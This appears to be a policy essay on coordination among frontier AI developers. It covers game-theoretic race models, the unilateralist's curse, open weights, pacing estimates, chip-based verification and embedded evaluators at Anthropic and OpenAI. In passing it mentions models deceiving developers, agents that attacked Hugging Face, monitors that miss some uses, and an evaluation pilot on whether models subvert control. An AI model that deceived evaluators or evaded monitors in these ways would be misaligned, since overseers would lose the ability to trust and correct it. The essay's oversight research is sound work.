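Katja Grace, who led the 2023 survey of AI researchers, suspects that people blame game theory for what may be a lack of effort. In *An easy coordination problem?*, Grace (2026) points out that Altman, Musk, Hassabis and Amodei all say that AI is extremely dangerous, and that all four are rich, powerful and unusually able. One of them has been a world team champion at Diplomacy, a board game about making and breaking alliances. If they decided together that they wanted a mutual pause, she thinks they could probably win over the other people they needed and work out how to police it. She thinks they are not trying as hard as they could.

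She published this in April 2026, and events in September partly supported her. After Amodei publicly called for pacing, the other three backed the idea within hours, so talking to one another was evidently not the obstacle. But no joint slowdown followed, and Anthropic alone delayed its next model.

Some of the obstacles to a joint slowdown are real. Competitors may need government support to coordinate lawfully. Zuckerberg, who is not among Grace's four, opposes a joint slowdown, and a Chinese developer close behind could overtake the companies that paused.

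Grace asks what exactly the problem with China is, and whether the Americans have nothing its leader wants. China wants advanced chips, but the US government controls chip exports, so the executives cannot offer them. Amodei would not want to, because he proposes to seek safety agreements with China while "holding the line on export controls". An American negotiator who followed his advice would be asking Beijing to slow down while withholding the most obvious thing to offer in return. Withholding chips is a choice that people could make differently, which supports Grace's view that coordination is less impossible than it looks.

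### The race to the top

Amodei has long argued that competition can also improve safety. He accepts that commercial pressure can drive a race to the bottom, but he thinks a race to the top can counteract it. He means that a company can show that responsible practices are possible and then put rivals at a disadvantage if they don't copy them. This is different from racing to build safe AI before somebody else builds unsafe AI.

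A company could publish a safety technique that others adopt because it works. Talented people prefer to work for a responsible employer, so its rivals might improve their practices to compete for staff. Customers or journalists sometimes apply similar pressure. Detailed public reports about a model's risks can also help outsiders oversee the whole industry.

Amodei's evidence comes mainly from hiring. Anthropic has recruited thousands of candidates, and he says that many joined because of a particular responsible practice. He asks them to name that practice to the companies they turned down. After a few candidates have done so, he writes, other companies "almost without fail" become much more interested in it.

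He does not say which practices or companies these were, and a company can become interested in a practice without changing what it does. A clearer example is that soon after Anthropic promised to admit embedded evaluators, OpenAI made the same promise. Safety frameworks spread in a similar way, but many developers had also promised governments at Seoul that they would publish one, so competition was only part of the reason.

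Competition has also pushed Anthropic to weaken its safety commitments, most clearly when it dropped its unconditional promise to pause. A race to the top probably works best for practices that are cheap and easy to notice. Job candidates can see whether a company publishes its risk reports, and customers can see whether its agents cheat. But neither group can easily check how well the company protects its model weights, and neither rewards it much for deciding not to train a model.

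The main objection is that a company has to be near the front to have much influence, and by getting there it speeds up everyone else. Amodei concedes that the race to the top works better for the leading company, though it works to some extent for others, and that "being ahead also accelerates the field". In Armstrong's model, a strong new competitor does harm both by adding a team to the race and by narrowing the gap between the first team and the second. To do more good than harm, Anthropic has to improve other companies' safety through its example by more than it reduces their safety by competing.

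Amodei thinks Anthropic has made the world safer, and he points to the occasions when it gave up revenue or part of its lead. Those sacrifices don't prove that it has, because nobody can observe how OpenAI and Google would have behaved without Anthropic as a rival.

### Five conditions for cooperation

Askell, Brundage and Hadfield, who all worked at OpenAI when they wrote their paper, identify five conditions that make companies more likely to cooperate on safety. None is necessary, and each can be stronger or weaker.

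| Condition | What it means | Does it hold in late 2026? |
|---|---|---|
| High trust | Each company expects the others to be careful | Partly among American companies, hardly at all between the US and China |
| Shared upside | All gain a lot if all are careful | Yes, if they can avoid a catastrophe or a public backlash |
| Low exposure | A company loses little if it is careful and others are not | Only for short delays |
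| Low advantage | A company gains little by cutting safety while others are careful | Mostly not |
| Shared downside | All lose a lot if all cut safety | Probably, but some leaders do not believe it |

The American companies have some reason to trust each other because they have promised outside audits and embedded evaluators. The US and Chinese governments have an incident channel, but there is no sign yet that either has used it.

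Low exposure and low advantage are the weakest of the five. Anthropic could withstand a six-week delay, but a year's delay would lose it far more than its lead. The advantage of racing may also be growing. If AI is now speeding up its own development, as Amodei believes, a company that gets slightly ahead could soon be far ahead. But rivals have so far caught up with each new model within months, which limits what the winner gains.

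Whether AI leaders share a reason to avoid a reckless race depends on what they believe about the risks as well as on the risks themselves. Amodei and Altman say they fear a catastrophe, so they should see a reckless race as a loss for everyone. Zuckerberg and Huang would leave each company to manage its own risks, so a race without coordination looks to them much like ordinary competition.

Askell and colleagues add that the conditions affect one another. A company that has more to gain from cooperation is easier to trust, and being trusted increases what it can gain. Distrust also reinforces itself. Cooperation is easier when rivals expect to deal with each other many times, because they can build trust gradually and punish anyone who breaks it. If progress became so fast that a single system decided the outcome, they would have no later chance to do either. Companies that hope to build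 trust therefore have a reason to start before their models can automate AI research.

Promising to help the winner is one way to make losing less frightening. In 2018 OpenAI said that if a safety-conscious project that shared its values came close to artificial general intelligence first, it would "stop competing with and start assisting this project". In Armstrong's terms, such a promise brings enmity close to zero, so the leader can be careful even with a small lead. But it left OpenAI to judge which rivals shared its values and when they were close enough, and in 2026 OpenAI is still competing with all of them.

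## What happens if one actor disagrees?

The effect of one developer's refusal depends on the danger. If five of six frontier developers took strict precautions and the sixth refused, the world might be nearly as safe as if all six had agreed, or hardly safer than if none had.

Hirshleifer (1983), in *From weakest-link to best-shot*, compared three ways in which separate efforts can combine into a public good, something that benefits everyone whether or not they helped provide it. In the first, which economists had usually assumed, only the total effort matters. In the second, the result depends on the weakest effort. A flood wall, for example, is only as good as its lowest stretch, so the town's safety depends on the least careful builder. In the third, the result depends on the best effort, as in a search for a vaccine, where one laboratory's success is enough.

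AI safety includes problems of all three kinds. In this table, three developers put in 2, 6 and 9 units of effort.

| Who decides how safe everyone is | Hirshleifer's term | Safety achieved | An AI danger that fits |
|---|---|---|---|
| The least careful actor | Weakest link | 2 | Terrorists get help with a biological weapon from whichever capable model has the poorest safeguards |
| The most careful actor | Best shot | 9 | Models deceive their developers, until one company finds a way to detect it and publishes the method |
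| Everyone together | Summation | 17 | Criminals use AI to exploit flaws in common software, and each flaw that somebody fixes leaves them one fewer |

It is disputed whether loss of control is a weakest-link problem. One system that escapes could harm everybody, but Amodei expects well-built AI systems to be among the best tools for defending against badly built ones. If he is right, the most careful developers could partly make up for the least careful. The answer may change as models improve, because AI defenders might contain agents like those that broke into Hugging Face, but not a system far more capable than they are.

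How efforts combine also affects how hard people try. Hirshleifer found that people neglect a public good less under the weakest-link rule than under summation, because nobody else can make up for their shirking. They neglect it more under the best-shot rule, because everyone is tempted to wait for someone else to succeed. He used this to explain why people behave unselfishly in disasters, when a community's survival may depend on each person doing their duty. Harrison and Hirshleifer tested the idea in the laboratory in *An Experimental Evaluation of Weakest-Link/Best-Shot Models of Public Goods*, and the results strongly confirmed it.

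This is mildly encouraging for weakest-link dangers, but it assumes that everyone values the public good. A chief executive who doubts that a danger exists has no reason to do more merely because the others can't compensate. It also helps to know how much effort is enough. *One bad apple spoils the barrel?* (Carlsson, Ek and Lange, 2024) reports an experiment in which contributions had to reach a threshold, but players did not know exactly what it was. This uncertainty was especially harmful under the weakest-link rule. AI developers face a similar uncertainty about how much precaution would be enough.

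### Five careful developers and a careless one

Suppose five developers each have a 1 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe over some period, and a sixth has a 10 per cent chance. One catastrophe is enough to harm everyone. If the failures are independent, the chance that all six avoid causing one is 0.99⁵ × 0.90, or about 85.6 per cent, so the chance of at least one catastrophe is about 14.4 per cent.

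| Change | Risk if failures are independent | Risk if the careful five fail only when the sixth does |
|---|---|---|
| None | 14.4% | 10% |
| The five become perfectly safe | 10% | 10% |
| The sixth halves its risk | 9.7% | 5% |

If the developers' failures are independent, halving the sixth developer's risk reduces the overall risk slightly more than eliminating the risk from the other five. It is probably also easier, because a careless developer can copy existing precautions, whereas nobody knows how to remove the last 1 per cent of risk.

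Real failures are unlikely to be independent. Developers use similar training methods and hire one another's staff, so several could have the same unnoticed flaw. *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (Carlsmith, 2022) points out that their systems can be safe or unsafe in similar ways even if the developers never coordinate. The last column of the table shows an extreme case, in which the five careful developers fail only when the sixth does. The total risk is lower than if the failures were independent, because they overlap, but the five can't reduce it by improving only their own systems. However the failures are related, the total stays between 10 per cent, the sixth developer's own risk, and 15 per cent, the sum of all six developers' risks.

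The example also assumes that nobody can stop a catastrophe once it has begun, and that each developer's risk stays the same whatever its rivals do. The race models give reasons to doubt the second assumption. If the five careful developers each let their risk rise from 1 to 3 per cent to keep up with the sixth, the total risk rises to 22.7 per cent, even though the sixth developer's own risk is unchanged. If they keep their risk at 1 per cent instead, Carlsmith suggests that the least cautious developers might increasingly have the most powerful systems, but adds that responsible developers may have more talent and resources, which would counteract this.

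Penalising the careless developer isn't always the best response. *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI* (2023) models a government that subsidises computing power for one of two competitors. If they differ in how bad they think a disaster would be, subsidising the less worried one is often safer. The more worried competitor will not give up much safety to keep pace, whereas the less worried one might if its rival got the subsidy. Subsidising the careful competitor often improves safety if it is much more careful than the other, but can backfire if it is only somewhat more careful. But any government would find it hard to justify rewarding the company that took safety less seriously.

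Regulating only some of the companies can also backfire. *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (2025) models a company that builds a general-purpose system and a specialist firm that adapts it for a particular use. A weak safety standard for the specialist alone can be worse than no standard. Applying a suitable standard to both companies improves safety and performance, because it commits each to doing its share.

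### Six well-meaning developers

The developer that goes ahead may be careful and well-intentioned. *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016) shows that if any member of a group can act alone, the group will act too often, even when every member wants the best for everyone. The paper calls this the unilateralist's curse.

Six developers might each have to decide whether to let a new kind of AI agent run without supervision. If the agent is unsafe and each developer independently has a 10 per cent chance of wrongly thinking it safe, the chance that all six judge correctly is 0.9⁶, or 53 per cent. There is therefore about a 47 per cent chance that at least one goes ahead. With twelve developers, it would be 72 per cent. In general, with *N* actors who each have a probability *p* of making this mistake, the chance that at least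 one acts on it is 1 − (1 − *p*)ᴺ.

Even if developers aren't biased towards action, and their errors are pessimistic as often as optimistic, the most optimistic developer decides what happens. Auctions have a similar problem, known as the winner's curse, in which the highest bidder has often overestimated the item's value. Bostrom and colleagues give the example of Thomas Austin, a landowner who had a dozen or two rabbits brought to Australia in 1859. Many others could have done so. Austin thought a few rabbits "could do little harm", and their descendants destroyed large areas of farmland.

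As a remedy, Bostrom and colleagues propose a principle of conformity. People who could act alone should become less willing to do so, by enough to cancel the group's bias. They could do this in several ways:

- They can share their evidence and reasoning, though some of it may be secret or dangerous to reveal, and they may still disagree afterwards.
- They can demand stronger evidence, by asking what they would believe if they were the most optimistic member of the group. In one example, a lone actor should go ahead if it estimates any net benefit at all. If four actors could each go ahead, each should wait until its estimated benefit is at least as large as the typical error in such estimates.
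- They can defer to the group, for instance by holding a majority vote, while keeping their own opinions.

Voting works very well against the mistake in the example, but it has a cost when most of the voters are wrong. Here is how often the six developers would take a step if a majority means four of them:

| The step | If each may act alone | If a majority must agree |
|---|---|---|
| Unsafe, and each has a 10% chance of thinking it safe | 47% | 0.1% |
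| Safe and useful, and each has a 60% chance of thinking it dangerous | 95% | 18% |

A vote is therefore most valuable when a mistaken release would do far more harm than a mistaken delay. But it gives little protection if the voters make the same mistake for the same reason. If all six developers relied on one faulty test, for example, they could all vote to release a dangerous model.

Bostrom and colleagues consider the objection that much progress has come from people who defied the majority. Daniel Ellsberg, for example, leaked the Pentagon Papers, which revealed how badly the Vietnam War was going, though most people with access to them presumably thought he shouldn't. Bostrom and colleagues reply that people may remember the successes of such people better than the failures, and that a vote could include everyone affected, not just those able to act. *The Unilateralist’s “Curse” Is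 Mostly Good*, a reply to their paper, treats people acting alone as less of a concern, and notes that people often invoke the curse when they want to stop somebody else.

Who gets a vote matters a lot for AI, because people who think frontier AI is too dangerous to build mostly don't run companies that build it. A vote among developers would leave many of them out. Bostrom and colleagues discuss the question of who should vote in general terms, and also ask whether an actor that intends to ignore the result should have a vote.

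The curse can also block safety agreements. Suppose a treaty that would benefit everyone needs the consent of six governments, and each has a 10 per cent chance of wrongly thinking it harmful. There is again a 47 per cent chance that at least one refuses and blocks it. The consensus rule that weakened the Geneva text on autonomous weapons gives each of 128 governments the power to block agreement.

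### Once the weights are public

The unilateralist's curse is most severe when an action is irreversible. Publishing a model's weights is irreversible because nobody can recall the copies, whereas a developer that waits can still publish next month. The developer that publishes also decides for its rivals. They may have spent heavily on blocking requests about biological weapons, but a person they refuse can use the open model instead.

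The rivals' precautions can still give defenders time. Moonshot's open-weight model of October 2026 roughly matched Anthropic's June model on some hacking tests, so for those skills the restrictions on Anthropic's model may have given defenders about four months. That is enough to repair a lot of software if people are working on it. It is much less useful against a new pathogen, because developing a vaccine and giving it to billions of people takes longer.

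The case for openness is nevertheless serious, and part of it is about safety. Outside researchers can examine an open model's internals and retrain it to learn how dangerous behaviour arises, without needing the developer's permission. A hospital can run the model without sending patients' records to anyone. A small country can keep using it for cyberdefence even if a foreign company or government objects. Open models also make it harder for a few companies to decide who benefits from AI.

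Bostrom and colleagues describe an older dispute of this kind. Until the late 1970s, probably only four governments knew how a hydrogen bomb worked, and all four kept it secret. Staff at the *Progressive*, an American magazine, pieced the design together and published it because they thought secrecy left nuclear policy to a small elite. They accepted that they might help other countries build the bomb. Bostrom and colleagues think it may be too soon to say whether publication was a mistake, which shows how hard such decisions are to judge even decades later.

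The case for publishing is weakest for the first open model with a new and dangerous ability, because a model that adds little to what people can already download does little extra damage. Even for that first model, waiting a year would preserve many of the benefits for researchers and hospitals while giving defenders more time. But the developer would lose much of its popularity, since a year-old model has many better competitors. A single developer that refused to wait would also undermine any rule requiring the delay.

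### How much time can a lead buy?

An actor that refuses to slow down also limits how much its rivals can slow down, if they are determined to stay ahead of it. A country with a six-month lead can delay its progress by a total of six months before its rival catches up. It could do this by stopping for six months or by working at half speed for a year.

This limit matters to anyone who, like Amodei, wants to stay ahead of authoritarian states. In September Amodei argued that coordinated pacing could give developers time for safety work without the United States losing its lead. But that lead is four to seven months, which is too short to provide the extra year or two he wanted. To get that much time, the United States would also have to slow China down, by agreement or by restricting its access to chips. Amodei proposes trying both.

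The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, estimates that Anthropic's own six-week postponement of one pretraining run delays dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days (Lifland, 2026, *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*). Anthropic continued its other research in the meantime. Lifland thinks the estimate is slightly too low. He expects Anthropic's 14-day waiting period to have a larger effect if it continues while AI takes over more of the company's research. Amodei has suggested that the law require a waiting period of 60 to 90 days at first.

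*Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Larsen and Dean, 2026), by two of Lifland's colleagues, makes a stronger proposal. It calls on AI companies to disclose how they use their computing power, have an independent auditor check the figures, and then shift most of that power from making models more capable to other uses, such as serving customers and safety research.

| Measure | Estimated delay |
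|---|---|
| Postponing one pretraining run by six weeks | 2 to 3 days to dangerous capabilities |
| Waiting 14 days before using each new model for AI research | About 2 weeks to full automation of AI research; about 4 weeks to automation of nearly all white-collar work |
| Waiting 60 to 90 days | About 2 months to full automation of AI research; about 3.5 to 5 months to automation of nearly all white-collar work |
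| Limiting capabilities research to 15% of computing power | About a year to an intelligence explosion |

The estimates for 60 to 90 days generously assume that the rule starts in January 2027 and covers every small improvement to a model. All the figures come from one group, which expects AI to improve itself very quickly, and Lifland stresses that they are very uncertain. The figures are better for comparing the measures than for predicting dates. Only the last measure would gain as much time as Amodei wants, and a year is longer than the American lead.

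Larsen and Dean think even a year would probably not be enough to prevent AI from taking over. Lifland thinks reducing the risk to a very low level would take many years of slower progress, because researchers are more than a year or two from knowing how to align superintelligence with high confidence. The American lead is much shorter than that, so he concludes that an international deal is probably necessary. He wants the United States to pause AI research as soon as possible, to gain time and show China that it is serious, and then try very hard to negotiate. If the talks failed and China seemed determined to race, he would have the United States resume research as slowly as it could without losing, while trying to slow China down.

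In *AI 2040*, Kokotajlo, Larsen and colleagues (2026) describe what a successful deal might look like. In their scenario, superintelligence would have arrived in 2030, but the American and Chinese governments delay it until 2040. They call this a recommendation, not a prediction.

Lifland and Amodei disagree mainly about how long alignment will take. If it takes a year or two, the United States might get most of that time from its lead and tighter chip controls, but no plausible lead would cover a decade. Lifland's plan is also risky because a pause would use up part of the lead before anyone knew whether China would agree. Goldstein and Salib argue in *How to Make an AI Deal With China* (2026) that China will not accept permanent second place, so the United States must be ready to threaten to throttle trade to get a mutual deal.

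People may also be measuring the lead in the wrong way. Parrack (2026) argues in *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?* that America's real advantage is having about nine times as much AI computing power as China, not being a few months ahead in research. If China had one unit of computing power and used half of it for research, the United States could match that half unit and still have 8.5 of its nine units left for running AI systems, 17 times what China would have left. A leading American company also has about 3.5 times the computing power of its Chinese counterpart, which Parrack estimates would let it do research about 1.9 times as fast if their models were equally good.

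Parrack adds that pacing might not slow America down much, because racing causes setbacks. OpenAI has lost weeks or months to failed training runs, forced pauses and a cancelled release. A lead is also worth little if China can steal the model weights, so time spent on security protects the lead. The argument depends on export controls continuing to work, which is less certain now that Meituan has trained a strong model entirely on Chinese chips. But it suggests that losing a few months would not destroy American power.

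In *The Race to What?*, Bauschard (2026) agrees that the United States can't simply stop while China continues, but thinks Amodei asserts the danger of a Chinese lead more than he demonstrates it. It is unclear how a slightly better model would lead to military domination when manufacturing, energy and alliances also matter. Rendall and colleagues report a similar dispute about nuclear weapons. Some analysts fear that AI could make a country's nuclear deterrent useless by finding its submarines and mobile missiles, while the political scientist James Fearon argues that countermeasures would defeat even superintelligence. The less decisive a lead is, the more of it a careful country can give up for safety.

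### Could disagreement make AI safer?

Careful developers may be able to limit the damage that a careless one does. In the earlier example, if the five could stop half of the catastrophes that the sixth would otherwise cause, the total risk would fall from 14.4 to 9.7 per cent. Parrack thinks America's computing power would let it run several AI defenders for every AI attacker that China could run. This would help most against cyberattacks, because defenders can look for flaws and fix them before attackers exploit them. But the defending systems have to be trustworthy themselves, and careful developers have to stay near the frontier to build them, which makes it harder for those developers to slow down.

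Different approaches to safety can also keep everyone from making the same mistake. Suppose each method of training a model has a 10 per cent chance of hiding a serious flaw.

| | At least one of six developers fails | All six fail |
|---|---|---|
| They all use the same method | 10% | 10% |
| Each uses a different, unrelated method | 47% | One in a million |

Whether developers should all train their models in the same way depends on whether loss of control is a weakest-link problem, in which a single failure is enough for a catastrophe. Nobody has settled this. If it is, using a variety of methods makes matters much worse. But if developers with sound methods can contain the others' failures, variety is very valuable, because at least one method will almost certainly work. Variety is safer while models are too weak for a failure to do much harm, since developers can then learn which methods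 work.

An agreement could also lock in a bad standard. Amodei wants to block models that reach certain levels of capability unless safety and security have improved to match. Lifland prefers limits on the computing power that companies use for AI research, and he doubts that the science of risk assessment is good enough to avoid disputes over individual models. If every developer adopted Amodei's rule and the safety tests missed something important, their models could all pass despite being unsafe. A developer that used another method might notice the problem. This is a good reason to tolerate disagreement about how to make AI safe, but not to tolerate a developer that makes little effort to do so.

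Agreement among the leaders could also give them too much power. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) objects to letting the industry regulate itself and notes that Amodei wants to slow a race his company is winning. If the leading companies set the pace together, an outsider that refused to join might be their only real competition.

Kokotajlo and his co-authors have warned that the race could end in an irreversible concentration of power, and they try to design an agreement that avoids this. In their scenario on the AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* website, all AI research becomes public and dozens of companies catch up with the frontier. That would spread power more widely, but many more actors could then make a dangerous mistake. If two dozen companies were free to act alone, and each had a 10 per cent chance of wrongly judging a step safe, there would be a 92 per cent chance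 that at least one took it. A world with that many frontier developers would need stricter common limits than one with six.

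## Can different values lead to common practices?

A rule that dozens of developers must follow has to suit people with very different beliefs, but each can support it for their own reasons without persuading the others. Suppose a Chinese official, an American general and a chief executive all want developers to report serious AI incidents within three days. The official wants to prevent public disorder, the general wants early warning of attacks, and the executive wants to learn from other companies' mistakes.

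### Agreement without shared reasons

The American philosopher John Rawls developed a version of this idea in *Political Liberalism* (1993). He asked how a free society could stay stable when its members had incompatible religions and moral outlooks. His answer was an overlapping consensus, in which people accept the same political principles, each for reasons drawn from their own outlook. A Christian might support religious freedom believing that forced faith is worthless, and an atheist might support it believing that governments should not judge religious beliefs.

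Rawls distinguished an overlapping consensus from a modus vivendi, a truce that lasts only while neither side can win. In the sixteenth century, he wrote, Catholics and Protestants each thought a ruler should uphold the true religion. They tolerated each other where they had to, and either would have stopped once it was strong enough. An overlapping consensus survives a change in the balance of power because each side believes in the rule.

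Some AI safety practices could pass that test. A company that pulled far ahead would still want to protect its model weights, since it would have more to lose from theft. An agreement between the United States and China to limit the pace of AI development would probably fail, because whichever country found a way to win would be tempted to drop it. Rawls was also writing about citizens who share a constitution and will accept fair terms if others do. Rival governments may not be willing to accept fair terms on that condition.

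In *Incompletely Theorized Agreements* (1995), the legal scholar Cass Sunstein observed that judges often agree on how to decide a case, and sometimes on a modest rule, without agreeing on a deeper theory. People outside courts do this too. Three people may agree to protect an endangered species, one out of duty to nature, another because it keeps an ecosystem stable, and a third because it might yield a medicine. Nobody has to give up a basic belief to reach this kind of agreement, and people who lose a dispute lose only that one decision.

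Such agreements give little guidance in a new case where the reasons behind them conflict. If a model deceives its developer during a test but harms nobody, the executive in the example would want a report, while the Chinese official might see no need for one. They would have to decide whether the rule should count the deception as an incident, and their different reasons would matter again.

Charlotte Stix and Matthijs Maas applied Sunstein's idea to AI policy in *Bridging the gap* (2021). They were concerned about a divide between researchers focused on AI's present harms, such as biased algorithms, and those focused on its long-term dangers. They proposed that the two groups work together on selected policies that served both, while keeping their separate views. Outside audits are an obvious candidate, because an auditor with good access can look for both discrimination and dangerous capabilities.

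Seán ÓhÉigeartaigh and colleagues in Britain and China made a similar case for cooperation between East Asia and the West in *Overcoming Barriers to Cross-cultural Cooperation in AI Ethics and Governance* (2020). They argued that people underestimate how much misunderstanding undermines trust and overestimate the role of fundamental disagreement. For example, Western accounts of China's social credit system often described a single score for every citizen, when it was a patchwork of separate schemes. Where values do differ, countries can still cooperate on some parts of AI, and can sometimes agree on a practical step while disagreeing about the principle behind it. The paper recommended translating more key documents and exchanging researchers.

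Translation helps with disputes that come from misunderstanding, but less with the dispute over a slowdown, because each government already understands that the other does not want to come second.

### Agreeing only on the words

People can also agree on a principle but disagree about what it requires. Sunstein noted this reverse case, and AI ethics has many examples of it. In *The global landscape of AI ethics guidelines* (2019), Anna Jobin, Marcello Ienca and Effy Vayena reviewed 84 sets of guidelines from companies, governments and other bodies. No principle appeared in all of them, but five were common.

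| Principle | Guidelines that mention it, out of 84 |
|---|---|
| Transparency | 73 |
| Justice and fairness | 68 |
| Avoiding harm | 60 |
| Responsibility | 60 |
| Privacy | 47 |

These numbers make the agreement look stronger than it was. Jobin and her colleagues found that the guidelines differed on what the principles meant, why they mattered, whom they applied to and how to carry them out. Fairness could mean removing bias from an algorithm, a right to challenge a decision, or wide access to AI's benefits, depending on the guideline. A bank could satisfy the first meaning with a lending model that treats every ethnic group alike, but fail the second by giving rejected customers no way to appeal.

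The review shows that a shared vocabulary is weak evidence of agreement, and the terms "human control" and "pacing" now have the same problem. It does not show that negotiated rules must be vague, because these were separate documents and nobody had negotiated a common text. Negotiators can avoid some of the ambiguity by describing an action that an outsider could observe. For example, "report within 72 hours" leaves less room for interpretation than "be transparent".

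### Which safety research can rivals share?

Sharing research looks easier than agreeing on rules, but some safety research is also useful to a rival. *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (Bucknall et al., 2025) assesses four kinds of safety work for four risks. Cooperation might advance dangerous capabilities everywhere, help the rival more than oneself, expose sensitive information, or give the rival a chance to do harm, for instance by planting a flaw in shared software.

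They judged two kinds of work best suited to rivals: methods for verifying that others are keeping an agreement, and shared protocols, such as common procedures for testing a model or handling an incident. Both sides need to understand a verification method before either will rely on it, so keeping it secret would defeat its purpose. A protocol can describe how to run a test without revealing the results.

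The other two kinds were evaluations and shared technical infrastructure. Evaluations for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear dangers are especially awkward because they can involve information that governments have good reason to keep secret. Questions that test whether a model can help make a pathogen also show which steps experts consider hard, and a rival could learn from the results what the model can do. American and Chinese officials could therefore compare how they test models before release, as Bessent hoped they would, but keep their most sensitive test questions secret.

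### What can replace trust?

Parties can rely on an agreement without trusting each other if a party that cheats is likely to be caught in time and would lose more than it gained. Suppose a company can gain $200 million by secretly skipping a safeguard, and would have to pay $1 billion if caught. It would profit on average from cheating if the chance of being caught were below 20 per cent. If the penalty were only $1 million, it would profit even if it were certain to be caught.

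Cheating on an AI agreement is harder to catch in time than cheating on most weapons agreements. If inspectors discover a forbidden training run a year later, the model may already have helped build its successor. As in arms control, inspectors also need to see enough to detect cheating without learning the secrets that make a model valuable.

Large training runs do leave one useful trace, because they need thousands of specialised chips. Yonadav Shavit's *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (2023) set out a way to use it:

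1. Each advanced chip occasionally stores a fingerprint of the model weights it is working on, meaning a short code calculated from them.
2. The developer keeps a record of the training run, including the data, the code and intermediate versions of the model.
3. Inspectors examine a random sample of chips. They rerun short stretches of the recorded training to check that it produces weights with the same fingerprints.
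4. Governments track the sale of chips so that nobody can keep a large hidden stock.

Random sampling makes inspections more practical because inspectors don't have to check every chip. If a developer secretly used one chip in every hundred for a forbidden run, inspectors who checked 300 chips at random would have about a 95 per cent chance of finding at least one, however many chips the developer owned. If it used one in a thousand, they would need to check about 3,000 for the same chance. But inspectors cannot find a chip this way if it is missing from their list.

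*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025), by Mauricio Baker and colleagues, described six largely independent ways to verify compliance, including security features inside chips, monitoring devices attached to them, and protection for whistleblowers. The six overlap, so anyone cheating might have to defeat several at once. Baker's team thought states could eventually use these methods to verify rules on large-scale AI, but most of the technology had yet to be built or thoroughly tested.

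Changes in training have also made the inspectors' job harder. During reinforcement learning, a model spends much of its time generating answers, which looks a lot like serving customers. Two members of the AI Futures Project have proposed limiting research to a share of a company's computing power. Enforcing that limit would require inspectors who could tell this kind of training apart from serving customers.

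### Evaluators inside the companies

Counting chips shows how much training a company does, but someone has to look inside the company to learn whether it monitors its agents or whether they deceive it. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that outsiders who get access only to a finished model, shortly before release, get it too late. They could not have caught the agents that attacked Hugging Face, because that failure arose much earlier in development. They also miss dangers that depend on the company's procedures, such as monitors that do not cover every use of a model.

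Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced on 15 October that a team from METR had started work with employee-like access. A month later, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire as its assessors. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* gives the pilot's terms in unusual detail, so they can be compared with METR's position at Anthropic.

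| | METR at Anthropic | Transluce at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Duration | Ongoing, from October 2026 | Six weeks, from early December 2026 |
| What the evaluators see | Internal tools and systems, roughly as Anthropic's own risk team does | A handful of models, including at least one that only OpenAI uses, and selected tests, transcripts and safety documents |
| Who pays | Anthropic pays METR nothing but supplies equipment and offices | OpenAI pays Transluce nothing but supplies equipment, workspace and computing power |
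| What they may publish | Their findings, except for material in certain sensitive categories | Findings about released models only, after OpenAI has had a chance to request redactions |

Anthropic cannot veto what METR publishes, but it decides which material falls into the sensitive categories, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). These include customer data, legally privileged documents and details of how its models are built. Сизов (2026) reports in *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників* that METR is allowed to say publicly whether it thinks a redaction was justified. That right is valuable because readers cannot judge a gap in the evidence without knowing about it.

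METR published its first results on 5 November. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, because the material "could accelerate other AI developers". METR could still state its main conclusions about risk and describe what was missing.

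METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) also disagreed with Anthropic in part. It agreed that the catastrophic risk from the company's July models was low, but found it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. Five days later, in an amended filing for its stock-market listing, Anthropic said it had met its policy's threshold for AI-accelerated progress. It based this on what it expected from future models and on its overall rate of progress, so METR's review may not have been the cause. Investors and rivals could still compare the company's judgement with an outsider's, which nobody could have done a year earlier.

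Going by the race models, news that Anthropic is speeding up may make its rivals hurry. Redacting the technical details reduces that danger only partly.

OpenAI's evaluators have less freedom than Anthropic's. Altman promised "employee-like access" in September, but Transluce wrote that its access was not comparable to that. Apollo Research's team is larger, with six people for four months. *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026), by Apollo, says the team will examine whether training encourages models to subvert control, whether tests can provoke this behaviour, whether it happens in internal use, and whether monitors could detect the reasoning behind it.

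But according to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), if an employee who is not on an approved list contacts Apollo's evaluators, the evaluators must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. Assessors can ask to speak to employees who are not on the list. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that none of the assessors could read the company's internal Slack messages. OpenAI replied that no standards for embedded evaluation exist yet and that it expects to deepen its relationships with the assessors.

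Mowshowitz (2026) writes in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* that Apollo also cannot publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it some other way. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo can report the refusal. Mowshowitz thinks the programme plausibly satisfies the White House accord, which asked only for outside auditors or evaluators, but falls short of Altman's pledge. He is still glad that OpenAI chose credible partners without being forced to.

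### How independent are the evaluators?

More than 100 researchers and leaders of organisations, including Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell, set out a standard in September. AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026) asks companies to:

- choose independent evaluators that control their own reports and have no other significant business with the company
- use several evaluators with different expertise, and let them reveal where they disagree
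- allow them to publish, with narrow and time-limited redactions, and to speak directly to the board
- protect them from retaliation, including the loss of funding, after an unflattering report
- give them the access that senior employees doing similar work have

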